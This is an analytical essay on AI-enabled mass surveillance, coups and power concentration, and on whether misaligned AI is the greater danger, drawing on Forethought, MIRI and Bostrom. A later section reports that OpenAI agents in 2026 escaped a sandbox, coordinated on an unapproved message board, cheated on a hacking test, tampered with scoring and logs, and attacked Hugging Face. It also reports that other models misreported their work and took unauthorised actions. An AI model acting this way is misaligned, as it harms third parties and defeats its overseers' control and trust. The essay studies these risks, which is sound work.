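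That obstacle is now much smaller. As a rough estimate, if a person speaks 16,000 words a day and microphones pick up all of them, that is about 5.8 million words a year, or 7.8 million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, an LLM could read them for about $16. Microphones, transcription and identifying speakers would cost extra, and the microphones might well cost more than the reading.

Amodei's larger claim depends on much more powerful AI. He imagines systems that could break into almost any computer, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. A ruler could use these systems to find pockets of disloyalty and suppress them before they grew. This is a forecast, and the essay gives no evidence on how accurately software could infer opinions people have never expressed.

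Amodei regards domestic mass surveillance as entirely illegitimate and would support new legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, against AI-powered abuses. He has a stake in the issue because his company provides AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, but he also counts AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power.

### Rule-breaking and social progress

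In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, posted in July 2026, Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue that surveillance could also do harm long before anyone plans a protest. They expect systems that detect every small offence, link it to the offender's official record and impose a fine at once.

Their examples of what this would prevent are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Both were once illegal and widely thought immoral. Over several decades, many people came to see them as acceptable, and legislators and courts changed the law only afterward. In the meantime, some people had to break the law and show others that little harm followed. They could do so partly because the police could not afford to catch everyone. The loss of such experiments would be hard to notice, because the reforms they might have led to would never happen.

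*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on an internet forum, draws a different lesson from the same history. Its author, who is gay, thinks greater visibility helped bring acceptance because people learned that many gay men and women led ordinary lives. According to the essay, a society that learns a hidden fact about some of its members can accept them, remove them or pretend not to know.

But people who came out usually chose when and whom to tell. A surveillance system would have exposed them to the police and their employers first, at a time when removal was the more likely response. The forum essay recommends bringing criminal law into line with how people behave, because a speed limit that most drivers ignore makes little sense once the state can track every car. Both essays therefore treat complete enforcement of today's laws as dangerous. The main question is whether legislators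 would relax those laws before the technology arrived.

Schneier and Penney say that surveillance makes progress impossible to the extent that it stops such experiments. This is too strong, since reformers can campaign lawfully and point to places that have already changed their laws. Their examples better support the claim that progress would slow.

### How one missing person can stop a protest

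Protests depend even more directly on people who go first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

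Imagine 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are protesting. If the police had arrested the person with threshold 1 the night before, the first person would still protest, but the next most willing person would need to see two protesters and would see only one. The protest would end with one participant, although the other 98 people would be as discontented as before.

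More formally, let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If r people are protesting now, F(r) will be protesting at the next step, and the crowd stops growing when

F(r) = r

In the full crowd, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to 100. Without the person whose threshold is 1, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so growth stops at once. The same calculation works for other changes:

| Change to the crowd | Number who protest |
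|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 0 | 0 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 1 | 1 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 10 | 10 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 50 | 50 |
| Fear raises every threshold by 1 | 0 |

An arrest does the most to suppress a protest when it removes one of the first few people to join. A traditional secret police force could often identify the person with threshold 0, who was already protesting. Finding the people with thresholds 1 and 2 was harder because they had not yet done anything. If software can pick out likely early joiners from their messages and contacts, it extends surveillance to people whom practical obscurity used to protect. The last row of the table shows a chilling effect that involves no arrests and makes everyone only slightly more cautious.

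#### What the model assumes

The result depends on having exactly one person at each threshold. If the square instead held 200 people, two at each threshold from 0 to 99, and the police arrested one of the two with threshold 1, the other 199 would still protest. A movement is much harder to stop when several people are ready to take each early step.

Even in larger and more realistic crowds, a small difference in thresholds can greatly change how many people take part. Granovetter also gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. Only about six people took part when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, was slightly below 12.2, but nearly everyone did when it was slightly above.

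The simple model also assumes that thresholds stay fixed and that everyone can see how many others are protesting. But an arrest may anger people and lower their thresholds, and a friend's example may influence them more than a stranger's. If surveillance provokes enough anger, it can enlarge a protest. The model therefore shows how watching a few people could silence many, but not how often this happens.

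#### Hidden discontent

People also cannot see one another's thresholds. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who oppose the government but fear punishment support it in public, which he calls preference falsification. Each of them sees the others' apparent support and underestimates how many share their views. Discontent can then grow unseen for years, until a small event brings a few more people into the street and their example draws in others. In a survey that Kuran cites, about three-quarters of East Germans said after the revolution that it had taken them completely by surprise.

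In this account, repression hides discontent from the rulers as well as from the public. Ordinary surveillance may hide more of it by giving people another reason to lie. Mass spying could change this if it revealed private opinions. The rulers would know where opposition was growing, while their opponents would still not know about one another. The police could then act before the first few people inspired the rest. But people who know that software reads their messages may conceal their opinions in those messages too.

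### Can citizens watch the state?

Citizens also have access to cheap cameras and AI. David Brin, an American writer and scientist, argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that people should respond to surveillance by watching the powerful in return. In May 2020 a teenage bystander in Minneapolis, Darnella Frazier, filmed a police officer kneeling on the neck of George Floyd, who died. The police first said Floyd had died after a medical incident. Frazier's video contradicted that account and helped convict the officer of murder.

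Machine learning makes it cheaper for the public to scrutinize people in power. A newspaper can use an LLM to read thousands of leaked documents, and a campaign group can use face search to identify officers in footage. Neither needs to watch a whole population, so the high fixed costs of mass surveillance matter less to them. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* calls for "watchmen that watch the watchmen" to find and punish officials who misuse surveillance systems. That would work only if the officials could not control their overseers or alter the records of their own searches.

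The state still has powers that citizens lack, such as ordering a phone company to hand over a journalist's location history. Amodei adds that a population without powerful AI of its own would find it very difficult to overthrow a government that had it. Citizens also depend on others to act on what they find. Frazier's video led to a conviction because prosecutors brought charges and a jury heard the case, and a ruler who controls the courts can prevent both.

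Even under such a ruler, a video of a large crowd can persuade people to join by showing them that others share their anger. But the video has to stay online long enough for them to see it, which is less likely under automated monitoring like Russia's.

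## The view that obedient AI lets a few people take and keep power

The people who worked for the Stasi were expensive, and any of them could leak secrets or refuse an order. Some researchers think rulers' dependence on other people has protected freedom even more than the cost of surveillance has. A ruler needs police officers, soldiers, tax collectors and factory workers, and all of them can refuse to help. If AI could do their jobs and obeyed one person, it would remove that protection as well as making surveillance cheaper.

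Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this view in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They describe how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Most of their scenarios require AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning political strategy.

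### Why rulers need other people

Davidson discussed the paper in an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which global problems to work on. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summed up the starting point with the saying "no person rules alone". Even a dictator cannot collect taxes or carry guns all by himself, so he has to care what the people who do these things think of him.

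A simple calculation shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose an illegal plan needs n people, and each of them independently refuses or exposes it with probability p. The chance that everyone goes along is

(1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of dropping out, a plan that needs 10 people has a 90 percent chance of keeping them all. With 100 people the chance is 37 percent, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI did the work of 990 of those 1,000 people, the chance would rise back to 90 percent.

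Soldiers watch what other soldiers do when deciding whether to obey, so one refusal can lead to many, and a belief that everyone else is obeying can silence those with doubts. This is partly why very small forces have sometimes taken over countries while the rest of the army failed to step in. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) by 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana by 10 soldiers. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

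Copies of an AI model are even less independent of one another than soldiers are. If one copy accepts an order, the others probably will too, so a thousand copies may offer no more protection than one. This uniformity can also work against a ruler, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in every office. The protection therefore depends largely on who decides how the model behaves and whether anyone else can check.

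### How one person could control the AI

A leader might openly demand obedience. Forethought imagines a president who wants AI throughout the government to put his instructions first, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. In another scenario, the army buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specified which comes first when the two conflict. Such mistakes are plausible because presidents and generals have legitimate authority. It is hard to say in advance whom a machine should obey in a constitutional crisis, when courts and the president disagree about what is legal.

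An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace its researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to build a successor that appears to serve everyone but serves him. Each system would build the same loyalty into the next, until the army bought equipment that contained it. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims. Forethought judged in 2025 that these models' deception was basic and easy to discover, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would take so much technical work that someone would probably notice. The danger would grow if AI did that work and auditors had weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

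Finally, a few people might keep the best AI to themselves. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson says a leading company could one day run hundreds of millions of copies of systems as good as top human experts. A leader who secretly diverted 1 percent of the company's computers would have the equivalent of a million talented people planning how to seize power.

### From control of AI to control of a country

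Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It describes power grabs, economic forces and interference with what people can know, which she expects to reinforce one another. For example, a group that seized a government could enrich itself and control information, and its wealth could help it take over other institutions.

In a military coup, autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers who would otherwise have had to agree to it. The plotters could control these weapons through the official chain of command, a secret loyalty built into them, or hacking. Forethought also considers a company that builds its own army of drones in automated factories, where no human employee could raise the alarm.

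In a slower route, an elected leader can remove the limits on his power one at a time, which political scientists call backsliding. Davidson's examples are Venezuela under Hugo Chávez and Hungary under Viktor Orbán. AI could speed this up, even without robots, by replacing officials who might refuse or leak an order. Governments also often leave legal powers partly unused because they lack staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour could let them expand surveillance and enforce laws selectively against political opponents.

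Surveillance would help plotters at each stage of a power grab. Beforehand, they could identify the opposition leaders, judges and journalists most likely to organise resistance, and begin investigations against them. During the power grab, they would want to know which officials were wavering. A coup often succeeds because it seems inevitable, and an officer who quietly asks colleagues whether they will obey can destroy that impression. A system that reads officials' messages could find this officer within minutes. Others who knew of the system would also be afraid to ask, which would lower p in the formula above.

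Such a system would make many mistakes, because most officials who might refuse an order give little sign of it beforehand. Suppose 100 of a ministry's 10,000 officials are wavering, and software flags 80 of them, along with 5 percent of the others. It would flag 575 people, only 14 percent of them wavering. A ruler who depended on experienced staff could hardly dismiss all 575. If AI could do their jobs, he would lose little by dismissing them, so automation would also make inaccurate surveillance more useful to him.

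### A tax agency staffed by AI

In his March 2026 essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, the OpenAI computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines AI replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The agency's leaders could then open tax investigations of their political enemies on a large scale, which would require neither robots nor superhuman intelligence.

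Human auditors read the news, talk to colleagues and may recognise the names in their files, so one of them could work out that the agency was targeting the president's critics. An AI agent usually has only the information its operator gives it. Each agent would receive one taxpayer's file and an instruction to audit it, and might have no way to find out why the agency had chosen that person. Barak argues that even agents with good values could therefore take part in the abuse without recognising it.

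The scheme could work even if every audit were lawful. Suppose 200,000 people have donated to the opposition, and a tenth of them made tax errors serious enough to justify an audit. Checking each donor's return for an hour would occupy a hundred full-time employees for a year, and any of them could talk to a reporter. AI agents could check the returns separately and identify the 20,000 donors with errors. Each audit would rest on a real error, but the agency would not have audited government supporters who made similar errors.

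Agents that follow the law would therefore offer only partial protection. Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends keeping records of how people use AI and reviewing them later, because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. In the tax example, a reviewer could compare audit rates for donors to each party. If the agency audited 10 percent of opposition donors and 0.5 percent of other donors, the motive would be fairly clear. Barak likewise thinks AI can help with oversight as well as surveillance. The reviewer would have to be independent of the agency's leaders, though, and have access to records those leaders would prefer to hide.

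Barak says that current models are arguably already at or near the capability needed to automate much of the agency's work. He wrote the essay partly to discuss his company's contract with the US Department of War, but gives the views as his own. He gives no test results for this claim, and automating most of the work might still leave experienced staff in charge of difficult cases. But the example does not require complete automation. If AI only selected the targets and prepared the cases, far fewer people would learn how the agency had chosen the targets.

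### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Some researchers argue that governments could stop serving their citizens even if nobody planned a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other comes from the institutions' need for human labour, and is easy to overlook because every modern state so far has had that need.

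States need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats had to keep some public support. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on the public helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies, because their autocratic governments had invested in education and the rule of law.

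AI could weaken these incentives by replacing workers. Hadshar estimates for 80,000 Hours that about half the world's economic output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If much of this money went to the owners of AI instead, governments would depend more on taxing a few companies and much less on the prosperity of ordinary people. Elections might continue, but officials would lose less by ignoring voters between them.

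Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable. The comparison gives the argument some historical support, but the outcome is not inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that are strong before the new money arrives may survive it.

Workers would also lose the leverage that striking gives them. If machines could have done the work of East Germany's builders in 1953, their strike would have harmed the government much less. Citizens could still demonstrate, or persuade soldiers and officials to change sides, but they would have to find one another and organise first. Surveillance would expose the first few organisers, which would help a ruler keep power after taking it.

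Hadshar also considers whether a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI could become richer than the rest of the world combined. To stay ahead, it would have to keep its technology from spreading, even if that meant giving up some profitable trade. It would then have a strong reason to watch its own engineers, including any who wanted to warn the public.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that power has depended on human labour, but do not think a small group would necessarily end up with that power. Companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to AI because competitors did the same, until no human was really in control. Their argument therefore supports the claim that most people could lose power, but is less useful for predicting who would gain it.

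### Controlling what people can know

People would have good reason to resist a concentration of power, so anyone seeking power benefits if others do not notice it happening or cannot agree that it is. 80,000 Hours lists several ways AI could make such ignorance or disagreement more likely. Companies might keep their most capable systems secret, or AI might change society so quickly that only those with the best systems could keep up. People might also come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them.

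AI could also tailor persuasion to individuals. Hadshar imagines a campaign to win over each member of the US Congress separately, with offers of money and AI help for re-election. Surveillance would make such a campaign more effective, because private messages show what someone fears, wants or is hiding. It could also identify an official who had begun to collect evidence of wrongdoing, so that the plotters could discredit or dismiss that person before anything became public.

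Interference with information is the most speculative of her three routes. She calls it the least well studied and says people may already be fairly good at resisting manipulation. She thinks such interference would probably not be enough to concentrate power in a few hands, though it could help people who were also gaining wealth or control of institutions.

### Doubts among those who hold this view

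Hadshar ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but says its scope is highly uncertain. 80,000 Hours gives its top rating to the risk of a takeover by AI systems that seek power for themselves. Whether a human takeover would be worse is a separate dispute, and Hadshar does not think the answer is obvious. She also co-wrote the Forethought paper, so the two works are not independent support for the same conclusion.

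Competition might spread powerful AI widely. If many companies sold systems of similar quality, people could use them to check official claims, and no single group would have an overwhelming advantage. AI may also be less powerful than expected, or improve too slowly for one company to pull far ahead. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall because costs are rising, and notes that by April 2025 only three companies had ever led a difficult science test. The field was concentrated, but three rivals can still watch one another.

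Competition would do less to prevent the abuse that Barak describes. A tax agency does not need better AI than anyone else, because it already has citizens' financial records and the legal power to investigate people. It could carry out the abuse with ordinary commercial models, unless every capable supplier refused to provide them for this purpose or the courts intervened.

Hadshar points out that people who now have power would also resist losing it, including most politicians and business leaders, along with voters and the media in democracies. Fear of misaligned AI might restrain plotters too, since a system that helped them seize power could turn on them afterwards. Forethought accepts that this could happen, but replies that a leader might not realise the AI was deceiving him until he had carried out the coup.

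Hadshar suggests that a completely secure ruler might be less repressive. Dictators censor and imprison people partly because they fear losing power, and a ruler without that fear would have less reason to. She does not find this very convincing, because a secure ruler could still act out of spite or fanaticism. Such a ruler would also have little reason to fix mistakes that hurt only people without power.

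Attempts to prevent one kind of takeover could make another easier. For example, stricter government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to build systems secretly loyal to him or her, but might give officials more control over the same technology. Hadshar therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

### What needs only today's systems

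Some routes would require much more progress in AI than others. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup, and that all three ways it described of controlling AI depend on much more advanced systems. Models have improved considerably since then, and Barak's example requires far less advanced AI than Forethought's three do.

| Use of AI | What it requires | How close it is |
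|---|---|---|
| Finding critics | Reading messages and linking accounts to names | Possible now, with errors |
| Auditing political enemies | Reading financial records and applying tax rules | At or near current capability, according to Barak |
| Replacing most officials | Doing long and varied tasks reliably with little supervision | Unproven |
| Spreading a secret loyalty | Deceiving expert auditors over several generations of AI | Only basic deception in 2025, according to Forethought |
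| Replacing soldiers and most workers | Robots that match people at physical tasks | Needs significant advances, according to Forethought |

Forecasts for the last row vary widely. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that neither date is very reliable.

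A government could use the methods in the first two rows long before it could do without human soldiers. It could then find and prosecute its opponents with relatively few officials. But if a large crowd still gathered, the government would need soldiers to disperse it, and they could refuse.

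## The view that misaligned AI is the greater danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, think nobody is close to knowing how to make the most powerful AI obey anyone. If they are right, a ruler who replaced his soldiers with such AI would lose power along with everyone else. They also expect the result to be human extinction, which nobody could undo, whereas people have often outlived or overthrown tyrants.

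### A ruler can use powerful AI only if it obeys

This argument is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses why a government might race to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who expect such a race imagine a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power for the creator and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, odds that a reckless government might accept. They themselves think that building superintelligence would be global suicide, and that leaders who understood this would fear for their own lives and their children's.

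MIRI does not deny that an obedient superintelligence would give its owner enormous power. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that whoever had one would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. MIRI therefore differs from Forethought mainly on how likely obedience is. If a is the probability that a superintelligence obeys the people who run it, then

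probability of a human takeover that relies on superintelligence ≤ a

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That leaves less than 10 percent for all other outcomes, including a human takeover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, reports that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. That estimate leaves about 90 percent for other outcomes, and tyranny could account for much of it. Which danger someone considers greater can therefore depend on their estimate of extinction risk.

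The case for a low value of *a* starts from how engineers build AI. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody understands those numbers well enough to give the system a chosen goal. They point out that current models sometimes lie to users or cheat on tasks, even though developers try to prevent it.

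Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and often use contraception. Similarly, an AI rewarded for helpful answers might come to pursue something that was only correlated with helpfulness during training.

Such an AI could kill people without hating them. Soares said in an interview with Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". For example, an AI could starve people by covering farmland with power stations. Scher and colleagues write that it might also kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival.

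### Why extinction comes first

Scher and colleagues count mass surveillance and police-state oppression among the dangers that humanity could probably survive. They consider an AI takeover "greater and more irreversible". East Germany's dictatorship lasted forty years, but its citizens were still there to replace it when it fell, whereas extinction would leave nobody to rebuild.

This reasoning is weaker if a tyranny could never end. Scher and colleagues themselves warn of permanent authoritarian lock-in, so they do not assume that every tyrant eventually falls. Their ranking depends on judging that AI takeover is likely and that human tyranny would at least leave some chance of recovery.

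Someone can consider misaligned AI the greater danger and still take surveillance very seriously. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has called the risks of AI-enabled totalitarianism "at least 10% as important" as those he works on, according to *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, an online answer page about AI safety. The figure is a minimum, so he could consider the two nearly equal. Even a figure of exactly 10% would justify a good deal of work on totalitarianism if far fewer people were already working on it than on alignment.

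### Where the argument is weakest

A review of the book in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, concludes that the central thesis is unproven. It names three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

The period before then matters most for surveillance. A secret police force that uses an LLM to sort messages does not need a superintelligence, and it can tolerate many mistakes. If the model ignored one instruction in twenty, the police would have a worse tool but would still be in charge. Near-perfect obedience becomes essential only when disobedience could remove the ruler. Governments might therefore use imperfect AI against their opponents for years before they faced the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

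A human takeover during those years could also make an AI takeover more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on leaders to understand the threat and agree to a ban. A ruler who had silenced the country's scientists and journalists might never hear the warning, or hear it only from officials who had learned to agree with him. If he then decided to build a superintelligence, few people could stop him.

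Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, an American research organisation, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He doubts that the focus should be on AI escaping control. Many people find a rogue AI implausible, he says, and wrongly dismiss the whole danger as a result. He also thinks that much well-meant work on alignment speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

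Surveillance illustrates his point. Training an AI system to follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more reliable at censoring people or informing on them, unless its developers teach it to refuse such work. If alignment research only made AI obedient, it would reduce the danger that MIRI fears most but increase the one that Forethought describes.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

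Until recently, the evidence that AI disobeys came mostly from small experiments and minor misbehaviour. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They ran with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared computers, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally, and describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks they had been set.

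Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents used the board, although each ran in a separate sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

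At least one agent judged another agent's conduct malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Its refusal did not prevent the attack. A person who refuses to join a conspiracy can often go to the police or a newspaper, but an agent in a sandbox may have nobody to tell.

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. A company can fix a security hole without changing what its models will do when they find another one.

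#### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview carried by Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Jain said the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but had become worse at being honest about what it had or had not done. It had also become worse about pushing ahead without asking for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

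Jain said that a model that stops to ask about everything gives up too easily, while one that works around every obstacle may exceed its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the first problem, which OpenAI calls laziness, but fell short on staying within its limits.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in the released GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, that model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others use) in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs GPT-6 Astra continued even after the testers had said that anything not on their list was off limits. It sometimes reasoned that an action was not permitted, then took it anyway on the ground that it was harmless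 or not explicitly forbidden.

The institute ran these tests on simulated targets without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The 29.2 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real companies, but it shows that a clear instruction was sometimes not enough.

#### Obedience and takeover are different

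These cases are good evidence against assuming that more capable models will be more obedient. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its agents within bounds and employed people to do so, but it failed. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes the company's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

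They are much weaker evidence that AI would try to take control of a country. The agents in July were trying to score well on a test. OpenAI said they had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were also taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, which made hacking more likely than it would be in ordinary office work. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their argument never required malice. An AI that breaks rules to get a high score might break much more important ones if it were more capable and people stood in its way. That extrapolation is reasonable, but the incident does not show how far the behaviour would go.

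The investigation also had limits. OpenAI commissioned it and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

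A ruler might welcome a surveillance system that exceeded its authority by breaking into a newspaper's computers to find a source, but he would have more to fear from one that lied about its work. If a secret police force rewarded its AI for each plot it uncovered, a system that cheats on tests might forge the evidence. The ruler would then imprison loyal officials while his real opponents remained free. This could happen even if the AI never tried to replace him.

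OpenAI's decision also shows that developers can detect some disobedience and have reasons to correct it, since customers do not want a model that misreports its work. The company plans to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions and reward the right behaviour in further training. If this works, a will rise over time, and human misuse of obedient AI will become relatively more important. But MIRI expects the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Training could also teach a model to hide its deception from the tests, which would make better scores misleading.

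### The argument that safety requires surveillance

Some people who fear catastrophic technology think that preventing a disaster may require much more surveillance. The best-known version of this argument, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concerns dangerous technologies in general. *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the example of biological tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions of people.

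Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes his hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes before they happen, no authority can make all states cooperate, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

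The formula for a conspiracy's chance of keeping all its members also shows why he considers such drastic measures. Suppose a million people could build a devastating weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of getting through the year safely is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37 percent

If the police stopped 99 percent of attempts, the chance would rise to 99 percent a year, but only to about 61 percent over fifty years. They would have to stop about 99.98 percent to raise the fifty-year figure to 99 percent. Surveillance for this purpose has to catch almost every attempt, which means watching almost everyone.

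#### The freedom tag and its cost

Bostrom describes a device that could do this, which he ironically calls a "freedom tag". Everyone would wear one, and it would continuously transmit encrypted sound and video. Software would search this feed for signs of dangerous activity, and "freedom officers" would monitor the results and could intervene before an attack.

Bostrom calculates that tags costing $140 each would take less than 1 percent of the world's yearly output, according to *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a mailing-list post that reproduces an account of the paper. Tags for the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 percent of world output at market exchange rates, but about 0.8 percent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, so Bostrom's figure holds only on the second measure. Governments could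 afford the tags either way. The $140 is over six times the $22.20 a year in the earlier illustration of automated surveillance, which assumed that the government already had the data. Here the state would also have to supply a camera and microphone for every person.

The system would also need human reviewers. If the software wrongly flagged 1 person in 1,000 each day in a world of 8 billion, officers would face 8 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, about 167,000 officers would have to work each day. That is fewer than the Stasi's staff and informants combined, for a population nearly 500 times as large. The review would be affordable, but officers would examine the private lives of millions of innocent people every day.

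#### A system that could create the tyranny it survives

A tag that can detect someone building a weapon can also detect someone organising a strike. Whoever controlled the system could find the first few organisers of any opposition, anywhere in the world, and they would have no foreign country to flee to. Bostrom's remedy could therefore produce the lasting tyranny that Forethought and 80,000 Hours want to prevent.

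Bostrom does not recommend the system outright. A discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of his proposals, quotes him as saying that the strength of this reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also discusses the drawbacks of surveillance and global government. The essay's author accepted there that Bostrom offers a reason in favour rather than an overall verdict. The disagreement is then about how likely a black ball is and how likely a world government with such a system would be to abuse it. Neither probability has been measured, and a cost below 1 percent of output does not help settle either.

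Only AI could interpret the recordings of 8 billion people, so the surveillance system's operators would depend on the AI obeying them. If it were misaligned, they would have given it constant information about everyone who might try to switch it off.

#### Watching chips instead of people

Scher and colleagues propose something much narrower, an international agreement led by the United States and China to halt progress toward superintelligence. Training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the data centres that house them use as much power as small cities. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* points out that satellites can easily see these buildings. Inspectors could therefore monitor the machines without monitoring most people.

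The agreement would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those that use more than 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

But the limit would become inadequate if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below one within three years. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

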